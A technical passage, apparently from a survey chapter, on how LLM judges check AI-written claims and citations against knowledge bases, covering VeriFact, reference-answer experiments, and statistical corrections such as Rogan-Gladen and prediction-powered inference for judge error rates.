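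Published judge prompts differ in how they treat claims that the reference answer neither supports nor contradicts. In *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), the judge compares answers about financial regulation with official answers from the EU's banking and securities authorities. Any number, date or requirement that the official answer doesn't support counts against accuracy. The judge for *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on US company filings, penalises only direct contradictions. According to its prompt, this is because the judge is given the key points of the correct answer but not the filings, so it can't check whether an additional fact is unfounded.

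Each rule suits its own reference material to some extent, because a regulator's full answer is more likely than a short list of key points to contain everything relevant. But the *FinRegQA-EU* rule will still mark down some true additions, and the *Fin-RATE* rule lets an agent invent facts without penalty as long as none of them conflicts with the key points.

A probe also has to recognise when "not found" is the agent's correct answer. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), a study of legal documents, instructs its judge to prefer "not found" to a partial answer if the reference confirms that the documents don't contain the answer, but to prefer the partial answer if the reference contains the fact.

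### What different knowledge bases can settle

A claim's absence from a knowledge base is sometimes good evidence that the claim is false. If a shop records every refund in one database and an order has no refund entry, the shop probably hasn't refunded it. Database designers call this the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from a complete record as false. A textbook doesn't justify the same inference because it isn't a complete record.

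| Form | Example of a check | Usual method | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document passages | Does this chapter support the sentence that cites it? | An LLM compares the meaning of two texts | Very little |
| Case records, such as a patient's notes | Did this patient have a fever on Monday? | A search finds dated entries and an LLM reads them | The event may have happened without anyone writing it down |
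| Knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things | Does this drug belong to that class? | A query follows the links | The graph may be incomplete |
| Written policies | Did the agent's decision follow the rules? | An LLM finds the rule and its exceptions and applies them to the case | Depends on whether the policy lists what it allows or what it forbids |
| Live database | Does this order have a refund? | A program runs a query | The event probably hasn't happened, if the database is complete |

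Some claims have to be checked against more than one source. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) checks statements about patients with a database query that an LLM writes. In the paper's example, the claim is that a patient received a vasodilator, a drug that widens blood vessels. The patient's medication table contains nitroprusside, and a medical knowledge graph classifies nitroprusside as a vasodilator, so a query that joins the two confirms the claim. A search of the patient's record for the word "vasodilator" might have found nothing. The weak point is the query, because an empty result can mean that the patient never had such a drug or that the LLM wrote the query incorrectly.

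Finding the right provisions can be most of the work of checking an answer against written policies or laws. The two people who checked the LLM judge in *Beyond Case Law* needed no special legal training, because they had the official answer and the relevant legal documents.

### VeriFact: checking hospital summaries against patient records

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a probe that checks a text about a patient against that patient's own clinical notes. They tested it on the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during a hospital stay. The probe works in four steps:

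1. A program splits the summary into sentences, or an LLM rewrites it as atomic claims. The patient's notes go through the same process, and the resulting facts go into a searchable database.
2. For each statement, the system searches for related facts by meaning and by wording. A second model then ranks the results by relevance.
3. The judge receives the statement and up to 50 facts, along with details such as the type of note and the time of writing.
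4. The judge returns "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", with a reason.

According to one summary, a patient was put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes recorded that the tube was for a procedure and that staff removed it soon afterwards, so the verdict was "not supported". The summary also mentioned vomiting, which was not in the facts that the search returned, so the verdict on that statement was "not addressed".

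These labels don't completely separate statements that contradict the record from statements it doesn't address, because "not supported" also covers statements that the record supports only in part. Chung and colleagues kept three labels because a clinician would respond to each differently. A statement that the record doesn't address may be invented, or it may be new information that belongs in the record.

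The test used two summaries for each of 100 intensive-care patients, one written by the patient's doctors and one by Llama 3.1 70B, the open-weight model that also served as the judge. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements, or about two and a half minutes per label. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority decided the correct verdict. When all three disagreed, other doctors decided.

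On the LLM's summaries, VeriFact agreed with the final labels on at most 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of atomic claims. Clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of atomic claims. Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact may be better than the average clinician, but their comparison is uneven because they measure VeriFact against a majority vote and clinicians against one another. Each clinician differs from the majority only about half as often as from a colleague, so each agreed with the majority on about 92% of sentences and 94% of atomic claims. VeriFact was therefore about as good as a clinician on sentences and worse on atomic claims.

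Most statements in the LLM's summaries were supported, so a judge that marked every statement as supported would also have had high agreement with the clinicians. Where at least one clinician chose "not supported", average agreement among the clinicians themselves was only 31% to 34%.

Many statements in the doctors' own summaries had no support in the knowledge base because it was incomplete, even though the doctors may well have been right. They had spoken to the patients and read notes from other wards, but the research database contains mainly intensive-care notes and reports from radiology and cardiology. VeriFact often chose "not supported" for statements that the clinicians had labelled "not addressed". After the researchers merged the two labels, agreement rose by 10% to 15%, but only to 79.2% for atomic claims and 78.5% for sentences. A probe that counted all the unsupported statements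 as errors would have penalised doctors for using information missing from the database.

Splitting a text into claims can also introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out, including an infection around the eye. The LLM extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound had ruled out the infection, which makes no medical sense. But in the doctors' notes, 19.8% of whole sentences were too vague or incomplete to check or weren't statements at all, compared with only 0.4% of atomic claims.

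*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, August 2026) provides an updated dataset with 13,070 statements and verdicts from additional open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The dataset includes the facts the judge received for each verdict, so other researchers can work out whether a mistake came from the search or the judge.

### Wrong and missing reference answers

A reference answer is a very small knowledge base, so it is easy to alter in an experiment. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, then marked six language models' responses as correct or incorrect. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues used to introduce LLM judges.

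They found that 15 of the 40 reference answers supplied with those MT-Bench questions had either a wrong result or a correct result with invalid reasoning. GPT-4 had written these answers, and the researchers corrected all 15 before testing any judges.

Five models then judged the responses with different kinds of reference. These are their kappa values with the human verdicts, on questions that GPT-4o could answer:

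| Reference given to the judge | All questions | Judge could answer the question | Judge could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer by a person | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Correct answer by GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Answer altered to be wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A correct reference helps most when the judge doesn't know the answer, which is also when a user most needs the probe. With a human-written reference, a small model (Qwen 2.5 7B) could judge better than GPT-4o without one. The judge's own answer is a poor substitute. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two responses to questions it couldn't answer, using its own answers as references lowered kappa from 0.86 to 0.16.

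Wrong references did more harm than missing ones. A judge that strictly followed the wrong references would have rejected nearly every response, giving a kappa close to 0. The actual kappa was 0.21, which suggests that judges sometimes relied on their own knowledge instead, as they did in the experiments with swapped references. This protects a probe from some errors in its knowledge base, but the verdict doesn't show whether the judge relied on the reference or its own knowledge unless it has to quote the passage it used.

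Even a correct reference answer works well only for some tasks. On 500 pairs in one benchmark, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* measured a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good items and on bad ones. It was 0.645 with no material, 0.852 with the background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. The reference answer helped partly because a correct answer simply repeats it. In a separate test on 310 summaries, the judge tended to flag more correct sentences when given a reference summary, although the increase was statistically clear under only one of two scoring methods.

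The models in *No Free Labels* are old, and newer judges can answer more of the questions themselves. That should narrow the gap between judging with a correct reference and judging without one, but it won't help with facts that no model could have learned, such as yesterday's entry in a patient's record.

### When the search misses the decisive passage

Chung and colleagues varied four settings in VeriFact, and the number of facts given to the judge mattered most. Most verdicts stayed the same as this number rose from 5 to 50, but most of those that changed moved towards the clinicians' label. Agreement with the clinicians was still rising at 50, the most the hardware allowed. Agreement also improved when the search covered the patient's entire record instead of only the current hospital stay.

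Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, measured a similar problem on the agent's side. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote research briefs on 63 questions, each taken from a real paper. The knowledge base contained those papers and everything they cited, 1,062 documents in all. For each question, the relevant documents were those its source paper cited, so none could be missing from the knowledge base. The agent had to search for sources in half of the runs and received the relevant documents directly in the rest. Chaganti also varied how much of each source the agent could read.

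| Sources | Characters per source | Cited claims with support | Relevant papers cited | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search | 400 | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.179 |
| Found by search | 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.396 | 0.222 |
| Relevant papers supplied | 400 | 0.367 | 0.625 | 0.225 |
| Relevant papers supplied | 1,500 | 0.580 | 0.604 | 0.328 |

(The last column averages the product over the 63 tasks, so it differs slightly from the product of the averages.)

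With 1,500 characters per source, about 58% of cited claims were supported in both sets of briefs, although one set cited about 40% of the relevant papers and the other about 60%. A probe that checks only citations would therefore rate the two sets equally. The search returned fewer than half of the relevant papers, and letting the agent read more of each source didn't change that. A small language model checked the claims, without human verdicts, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates.

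If a probe uses the same search tool as the agent, it will tend to miss the same documents. For example, an agent might report that no trial has tested a drug because its search missed a trial that did. A probe that repeats the search would find nothing to contradict the claim. The probe would be less likely to miss the trial if it used a different search method or queries that the agent did not write.

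### A pilot on questions the material only partly covers

Many real questions have several parts, and the knowledge base covers only some of those parts. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a small test of such cases, dated November 2026. It has five scenarios, each with a three-part question. In one, a student asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the university requires and whether an average of 70% is enough. Each scenario has six versions of the reference material, which cover one, two or all three parts, making 30 cases.

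The judge gives each part one of six verdicts: a correct answer, a correct answer with an unsupported addition, a correct decision not to answer, an unsupported answer, an unnecessary "not covered" reply, or a refusal on safety grounds. Even a true addition counts as unsupported if the knowledge base doesn't support it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, each answered every case five times. Without special instructions, they made unsupported claims on 71% and 90% of the parts that the material didn't cover, respectively. After Mohammadi added one sentence telling them to answer only from the material and say when it didn't cover something, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. The remaining errors mostly overstated the material. For instance, according to the material, many job sites prohibit bots, but a model answered the question with a plain "No".

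Mohammadi labelled 20 responses blind for whether each contained at least one unsupported or added claim. The judge, also Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with his labels on 19, and the faithfulness score from Ragas, the tool by Es and colleagues, agreed on 15. Ragas gave every response less than full marks, so it agreed only on the 15 that did contain such a claim, the same result as flagging everything. It marked advice, simple arithmetic and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Mohammadi points out that Ragas measures whether an answer stays within its context, so the score is unsuitable when the right response is to say that the context has no answer.

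Agreement was lower on the judge's detailed verdicts. In three rounds of 30 parts each, the judge matched Mohammadi on 28, 18 and 20 parts. He changed the rubric between rounds, and the first version had no category for answers with an unsupported addition. Both he and the judge had difficulty telling an exact answer from a slightly strengthened one. He attributed 5 of the 12 disagreements in the second round to his own mistakes.

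He then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge the same responses. This table shows the share of parts that each model handled correctly without special instructions, either by answering from the material alone or by correctly leaving the part unanswered:

| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) |
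| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.08) |

Haiku's lead disappeared under the stricter judge. Haiku may have favoured its own writing, or it may have been a lenient judge of both models, and the data can't separate these explanations. When the models were told to stay within the material, Haiku scored higher under both judges, 0.99 to 0.87 and 0.90 to 0.81.

One person wrote the cases, the reference material and the rubric, and labelled the responses. With 20 responses, the 95% intervals for agreement run from 75% to almost 100% for the judge and from 51% to 91% for Ragas. The pilot is good evidence that a faithfulness score can fail on this kind of task, but it is not good evidence of how often the judge would be right on other material.

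### Choosing and maintaining the material

People who curate a knowledge base need to know the subject and have time to check the entries. Each question and answer in Krumdick and colleagues' finance set took about an hour to write and verify, while a model wrote the faulty MT-Bench references. Reviewers can also audit existing material. In *FinTradeBench* (2026), a benchmark on financial reasoning, they mark each reference answer as correct, needing a minor correction, seriously wrong or unverifiable. They also record fatal flaws, such as figures from the wrong company or period. Because they can mark an answer "unverifiable", reviewers don't have to approve it just because nothing contradicts it.

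If a knowledge base also stores AI-written text, a probe can mistake earlier AI errors for facts. For example, if a hospital saves a summary with an invented diagnosis, a probe may later find that diagnosis in the record and pass the next summary that repeats it. Chung and colleagues note that hospital records already contain old mistakes, some of which staff have copied from note to note, and that these remain searchable after someone corrects them in a newer note. A curator can reduce the risk by marking AI-written entries and keeping them out of the probe's search until a person confirms them.

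Because documents change, each verdict needs a record of the version it was based on. Chaganti froze his collection and computed a hash for it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. If an audit trail stores the hash with each verdict, a later reader can tell whether a claim that once passed now fails because the documents changed. A fixed collection like NIST's still becomes outdated. As You and colleagues point out, a judge that sees only the supplied material can't establish whether a dosage matches current prescribing information.

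A claim should be checked against documents that cover the period it refers to, which may not be the newest ones. A claim about a company's revenue in 2023 needs the accounts for 2023, even if later ones are available. *FinTradeBench* therefore requires questions to be answerable with the information available at the time they refer to, and counts the use of later information as a fatal flaw. A knowledge base should record when each document appeared and which period it covers, and the probe should compare both with the date of the claim. Filtering documents by date before the judge reads them is safer than relying on the judge to take the dates into account. In VeriFact, presenting the facts with their times in chronological order gave no clear advantage over ranking them by relevance, which led Chung and colleagues to suggest that the judge made little use of timing.

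When two documents disagree, some fields have an order of authority that can settle the conflict. For example, a statute outranks a guidance note. Where there is no such order, the probe should report the conflict and show both passages. Mohammadi's review of related work suggests that language models cope worse with bad evidence than with missing evidence. He cites Zhang and Wu, who found that models answered too readily when the evidence conflicted, and Setiawan, who found that telling models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Both studies tested models that answer questions, but an LLM judge could easily have the same weakness.

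The judge needs enough text to find the relevant evidence, but too much can make it less accurate. VeriFact improved with more facts, but those were short statements that a search had already selected. Chaganti cites two studies in which longer raw text worsened results. In one, citations were less accurate with full pages than with selected excerpts. In the other, small models found the same evidence less reliably in a long input. For a claim with a citation, the judge could start with the cited passage and its surrounding section, which would usually include any qualification in the next paragraph. One passage can be enough to support or contradict a claim, but "not found" applies to the whole knowledge base, so the probe should search more widely before it returns that verdict and record which documents it searched.

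## Turning verdicts into a measurement with known error

A probe's pass rate is the share of citations that a judge accepted, which can differ widely from the share that the sources support. Suppose 80% of one agent's citations are sound and 50% of another's. GPT-OSS-120B checks the better agent and GPT-5.4-mini the worse one, and both judges make mistakes at the rates they showed in the planted-error benchmark by Leung and colleagues. The better agent gets a pass rate of 43% and the worse one 48%, because GPT-OSS-120B rejects many more good citations than GPT-5.4-mini does.

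### From the pass rate to the true rate

Let t be the true share of good citations, r the judge's false rejection rate and a its false acceptance rate. The judge passes a share 1 − r of the good citations and a share a of the bad ones, so the pass rate p is:

p = t × (1 − r) + (1 − t) × a

Solving for t gives:

t = (p − a) ÷ (1 − r − a)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. This is how it works for a report in which 80% of the citations are sound:

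| | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate, r | 0.470 | 0.183 |
| False acceptance rate, a | 0.024 | 0.139 |
| Good citations that pass | 0.8 × 0.530 = 0.424 | 0.8 × 0.817 = 0.654 |
| Bad citations that pass | 0.2 × 0.024 = 0.005 | 0.2 × 0.139 = 0.028 |
| Pass rate, p | 0.429 | 0.681 |
| Corrected rate, t | (0.429 − 0.024) ÷ 0.506 = 0.80 | (0.681 − 0.139) ÷ 0.678 = 0.80 |

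The denominator, 1 − r − a, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad citations equally often. J is also the factor by which the raw pass rate shrinks real differences between agents. If one agent's share of good citations is 10 percentage points higher than another's, their raw pass rates will differ by about 5 points with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and about 7 with GPT-5.4-mini.

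Lee and colleagues show that the raw rate equals the true rate t only when t = a ÷ (a + r), which is 43% for GPT-5.4-mini. With this judge, the raw rate is too high for reports in which less than 43% of citations are good, and too low for reports in which more than 43% are.

The correction applies only to the overall pass rate, so individual verdicts can still be wrong. In a report with 190 good citations and 10 bad ones, GPT-OSS-120B would flag about 89 of the good ones and all or nearly all of the bad ones, so only about 10% of the flagged citations would be bad. For GPT-5.4-mini, the share would be about 20%. Correcting either judge's pass rate would still give the true rate of 95% on average.

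### When the error rates don't apply

The formula requires a judge that does better than chance and has the same error rates on the new report as on the labelled test. The share of good citations can differ between the two, so error rates from a benchmark where 18% of claims had support can, in principle, be used on a report where 80% do.

A judge's error rates from an adversarial test may not apply to ordinary reports. Planted errors differ from natural ones, and a judge may also reject fewer good citations when the writing is plain or the cited pages are short. Suppose GPT-5.4-mini's false rejection rate on ordinary reports is 10% instead of 18.3%. A report with 80% good citations would then get a pass rate of 75%, and correcting that with the benchmark's rates would give an estimate of 90% good citations.

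A corrected rate below 0% or above 100% is a useful warning that the benchmark's error rates may not fit the report being checked. GPT-OSS-120B passed only 53% of good citations in the benchmark, so it should pass about 53% of the citations in even a perfect report. If it passes 70% of the citations in a long report, the corrected rate is 134%, and the benchmark's error rates almost certainly don't fit that report. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0% and 100%, which is sensible for the final figure. But if an evaluator publishes only the trimmed value, readers can't see that the corrected rate was out of range.

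### The uncertainty that the correction adds

The error rates are estimates, and the division by J magnifies any mistake in them. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + t² × r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × a(1 − a)/m₀] ÷ J²

Here n is the number of citations the judge checks, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad citations in the labelled test. The 95% interval is roughly the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. (Their full version adds small adjustments for small samples.)

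The citation benchmark can serve as the labelled test (m₁ = 115, m₀ = 509). For a report with 100 citations, 80% of them sound, the formula then gives 80% ± 24 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 80% ± 16 points with GPT-5.4-mini. With 10,000 citations, the margins would still be ± 15 and ± 8 points. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the false rejection rate on only 115 supported claims.

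More labels on good citations would therefore help most. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels, m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(a/r) × m₁, which works best for accurate judges. For GPT-5.4-mini and a pass rate of 68%, the rule gives a ratio of about four bad citations to ten good ones, but the benchmark has more than four bad citations for each good one.

A person could estimate the agent's rate to within about 8 points by reading 100 citations, without any judge. To find when a judge does better, Lee and colleagues compare labeling a sample directly with using the same number of human labels to measure the accuracy of a judge, which can then give an unlimited number of verdicts. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad items, it gives the narrower interval only when it is right more than 85% of the time if half the items are good, about 89% if 80% are good, and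 about 96% if 95% are good. None of seven judges met this condition on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

This comparison covers a single evaluation. The correction has a bigger advantage when an organisation can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for many reports, provided the rates stay the same.

### Adding a few human labels to many verdicts

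Prediction-powered inference avoids the need to borrow error rates from another test. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific data, where a model can predict millions of measurements but people can make only a few. In a citation audit, people label a random sample of the agent's citations and the judge checks all of them:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled citations + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the labelled ones

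Suppose an agent has written 2,000 citations and people label 200 of them. They pass 160 (80%), while the judge passes 136 (68%), so the judge's pass rate is 12 points too low. If the judge also passes 68% of the other 1,800, the corrected estimate of the pass rate is 68% + 12 points = 80%. This correction doesn't require separate rates for false acceptance and false rejection.

The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is bad, but a bad judge can make it less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the judge's pass rates by a weight λ. Setting λ to 0 leaves the judge out, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a good choice of λ makes its variance no larger than it would be with the human labels alone.

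These are approximate 95% margins for the example, assuming a true rate of 80%. One column uses GPT-5.4-mini's error rates from the citation benchmark, and the other uses an imaginary judge that makes 5% errors of each kind:

| Method | GPT-5.4-mini | Judge with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels, no judge | ± 5.5 points | ± 5.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from the same 200 labels | ± 8.4 | ± 4.0 |
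| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ± 5.9 | ± 3.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ± 4.6 | ± 3.2 |

With the best λ, GPT-5.4-mini's 1,800 extra verdicts are worth about 90 extra human labels, and the better judge's verdicts are worth nearly 400. A moderately accurate judge therefore saves some human work, but much less than one label per verdict.

For prediction-powered inference, the labelled citations have to be a random sample of the ones the estimate covers. If people label only the suspicious ones, or use labels from an earlier batch, the estimate can be wrong. For example, if 90% of the citations in the labelled batch are good but only 80% in the new one, prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would give an estimate of about 83% from GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 80% on average, as long as the judge's error rates hadn't changed.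 Prediction-powered inference therefore fits better when people can label a random sample of the current agent's citations, and Rogan-Gladen when the judge is well tested and has stable error rates.

### Comparing two agents

A judge may be better at checking one agent's writing than another's. Suppose two agents both have 80% good citations. One stays close to the source's wording, and the judge wrongly rejects 10% of its good citations. The other paraphrases more, and the judge wrongly rejects 30%. If the judge also accepts 10% of each agent's bad citations, the pass rates are 74% and 58%. If an evaluator corrects both with the first agent's error rates, the results are 80% and 60%. The correction widens the gap from 16 to 20 percentage points, even though the agents have the same share of good citations.

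*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this with real data. Mistral Large judged answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers but 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (true lead: 4.8 points) | 95% interval |
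|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake much larger. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

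Even a judge that looks reasonable can mislead when two models are nearly equal. On maths questions, Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points. The judge's J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for the difference between these values included zero. The correction with shared rates still put Gemma's lead at −8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero, while PPI++ put it at −0.9. An evaluator who wants to rank agents therefore needs human labels from each agent's own output.

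### Running the same judge again

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same citation. Setting the temperature (the control for how random a model's output is) to zero reduces this variation but doesn't remove it, partly because a provider may process requests in different batches. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study by Yuan and colleagues in which such technical differences changed results by up to nine percentage points at temperature zero.

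Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from repeated answers to one question from the noise of drawing a particular set of questions. The same split works for a judge's verdicts:

variance of the pass rate = (B + W/k) ÷ n

B is the variance in pass rate between citations, W is the average variance between repeated verdicts on one citation, k is the number of runs and n is the number of citations. Suppose that of 100 citations, the judge always passes 70, always fails 20, and passes the other 10 half the time. Then B is 0.1625 and W is 0.025. One run gives a pass rate of 75% ± 8.5 points, and averaging ten runs reduces the margin only to ± 8.0. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 citations, so checking new ones would reduce the margin more than repeating the runs.

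The right margin also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. For one finished report, the 100 citations are the whole population, so the margin excludes B and reflects only variation between runs. It is ± 3.1 points with one run, or ± 1.0 with ten. The margin for a claim about the agent's citations in general must include B. Neither margin includes the judge's systematic errors.

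An average can hide how consistent the results are. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which language models scored about 83%. On one set, the models' results varied less on each question and more from question to question. A probe's average could also hide inconsistent verdicts, so it helps to publish the share of citations on which the verdict changed between runs.

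### Citations from the same report

Citations in one report resemble each other more than citations from different reports. They share a topic and some sources, and if the agent misreads a document early on, it may cite it wrongly several times. A thousand citations from 20 reports therefore contain less information than a thousand independent ones. If every report has c citations and the correlation between verdicts within a report is ρ (rho), the usual approximation is:

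clustered variance = simple variance × [1 + (c − 1) × ρ]

| Sample | ρ | Worth this many independent citations | Margin at a pass rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent citations | 0 | 1,000 | ± 2.5 points |
| 100 reports with 10 citations each | 0.1 | 526 | ± 3.4 |
| 20 reports with 50 citations each | 0.1 | 169 | ± 6.0 |

Even a weak correlation between citations in the same report matters when reports are long. With a fixed budget, labeling a few citations from each of many reports is better than labeling every citation in a few reports. When reports differ in length, an evaluator can calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole reports, as Dücker and colleagues did with banking tasks.

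Leung and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling individual claim-citation pairs, which treats the pairs as independent, although all 624 came from one report. If a judge makes more errors on some of the 25 topics than on others, these intervals are probably too narrow, and so are the margins calculated above from the same data. One report also can't show how much error rates vary between reports.

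### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of k judges have equal variance and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, averaging their verdicts is equivalent to using k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ] independent judges. With ρ = 0.6, three judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 1.6. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share, such as a tendency to reject paraphrases.

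In the citation benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 93.6% of decisions about relevance and support. Given their error rates, they would have agreed on only about 77% if their mistakes had been independent. Much of the overlap in their mistakes is probably due to citations that are hard for any model, but some of the gold labels may also be wrong, in which case both judges would be marked wrong for the same correct answer. The two models come from different companies, so choosing judges from different suppliers doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

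Different judges can still be more useful than repeated runs of one judge. Messing had three models judge whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, using five prompts, three temperatures and eight repetitions. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, while prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the cost of a single run with one judge and one prompt.

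Messing also compared judges with people on 50 responses about political institutions. A single combination of judge, prompt and temperature agreed with the majority of nine human raters 76.3% of the time on average. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80%, a modest gain given the extra calls.

### What to publish with a score

*Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to compare LLM judges' verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample, report uncertainty and keep complete logs of the judges' work. It suggests using prediction-powered inference and multiple judges to make scores more reliable, and warns against adjusting prompts on the same data that produce the final result. Evaluations of agents are outside its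 scope, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

Fiedler's checklist is more specific about judges. He asks evaluators to state whether they corrected the score and how, whether the labels came from the same model, what the error rates and J were, and which kinds of randomness the interval covers. For a probe, this would replace "68% of citations passed" with a statement such as:

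*GPT-5.4-mini passed 68 of 100 citations. After correction for its errors on a benchmark with 624 labelled citations, the estimate is 80% (95% interval 64% to 96%), assuming that the judge makes errors at the same rates on this agent's reports and that the labelled citations are independent.*

The interval is wide, but the raw figure of 68% is biased and has the same uncertainty without showing it. In Messing's safety test, 95% intervals that did not account for the choice of prompt and judge contained the right value only 80% of the time.

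### A stable score can measure the wrong thing

*Reliability*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, uses the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its readings are consistent, so it's reliable, but it isn't accurate. Because the error is known, we can correct it by subtracting two degrees, but no such correction would let us measure humidity with the thermometer.

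A probe can have the same problem. On the citation benchmark, a perfect judge of relevance would return 79.3%, with no error to correct. Using that score as a measure of grounding would overstate grounding by about 61 points, because only 18.4% of the claims had factual support. The correction formula can't detect this mistake because it moves the score towards whatever the human labels measure. The labels therefore have to use the same definition as the claim the evaluator wants to make.

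Sometimes the definition allows more than one reasonable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual practice of combining several people's ratings into one gold label in such cases. The citation benchmark shows signs of this problem. In 29% of the disputed decisions, at least one of the six labelling models gave a score of 0.5, although the rubric allowed only 0 or 1. If 75% of a report's citations clearly pass, 15% clearly fail and 10% could reasonably be judged either way, the true pass rate is anywhere from 75% to 85%. More labels won't narrow that range unless someone makes the rubric more precise, so reporting the 10% separately is more honest than forcing a verdict.

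Automation can also change what evaluators measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading favours properties that are easy for a machine to score, even when they are only substitutes for the property of interest. Citation support is easier to score than whether a report would lead its reader to a sound decision. To test whether citation support is a good substitute, researchers could have experts look for serious errors in a set of reports without seeing the probe's scores, then check whether the reports with higher scores contain fewer such errors.

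## Audits of research agents in use

Several teams have run automated citation checks on reports from publicly available research agents. The published pass rates depend on the agents and on how each team matched claims to sources, which pages it could open and how often its judge was wrong.

### DeepTRACE and its two matrices

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turns 16 common failures, identified by participants in an earlier user study, into eight measurements. GPT-5 splits an answer into statements and judges whether each listed source supports each statement. A citation matrix records which sources each statement cites, and a factual support matrix records which sources support it, cited or not.

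Suppose a short report on heat pumps makes three relevant statements and lists sources A, B and C. In this invented example, 1 means yes and 0 means no:

| Statement | Cites A | Cites B | Cites C | A supports | B supports | C supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Heat pumps use less energy than gas boilers. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Sales rose last year. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Prices will halve by 2030. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

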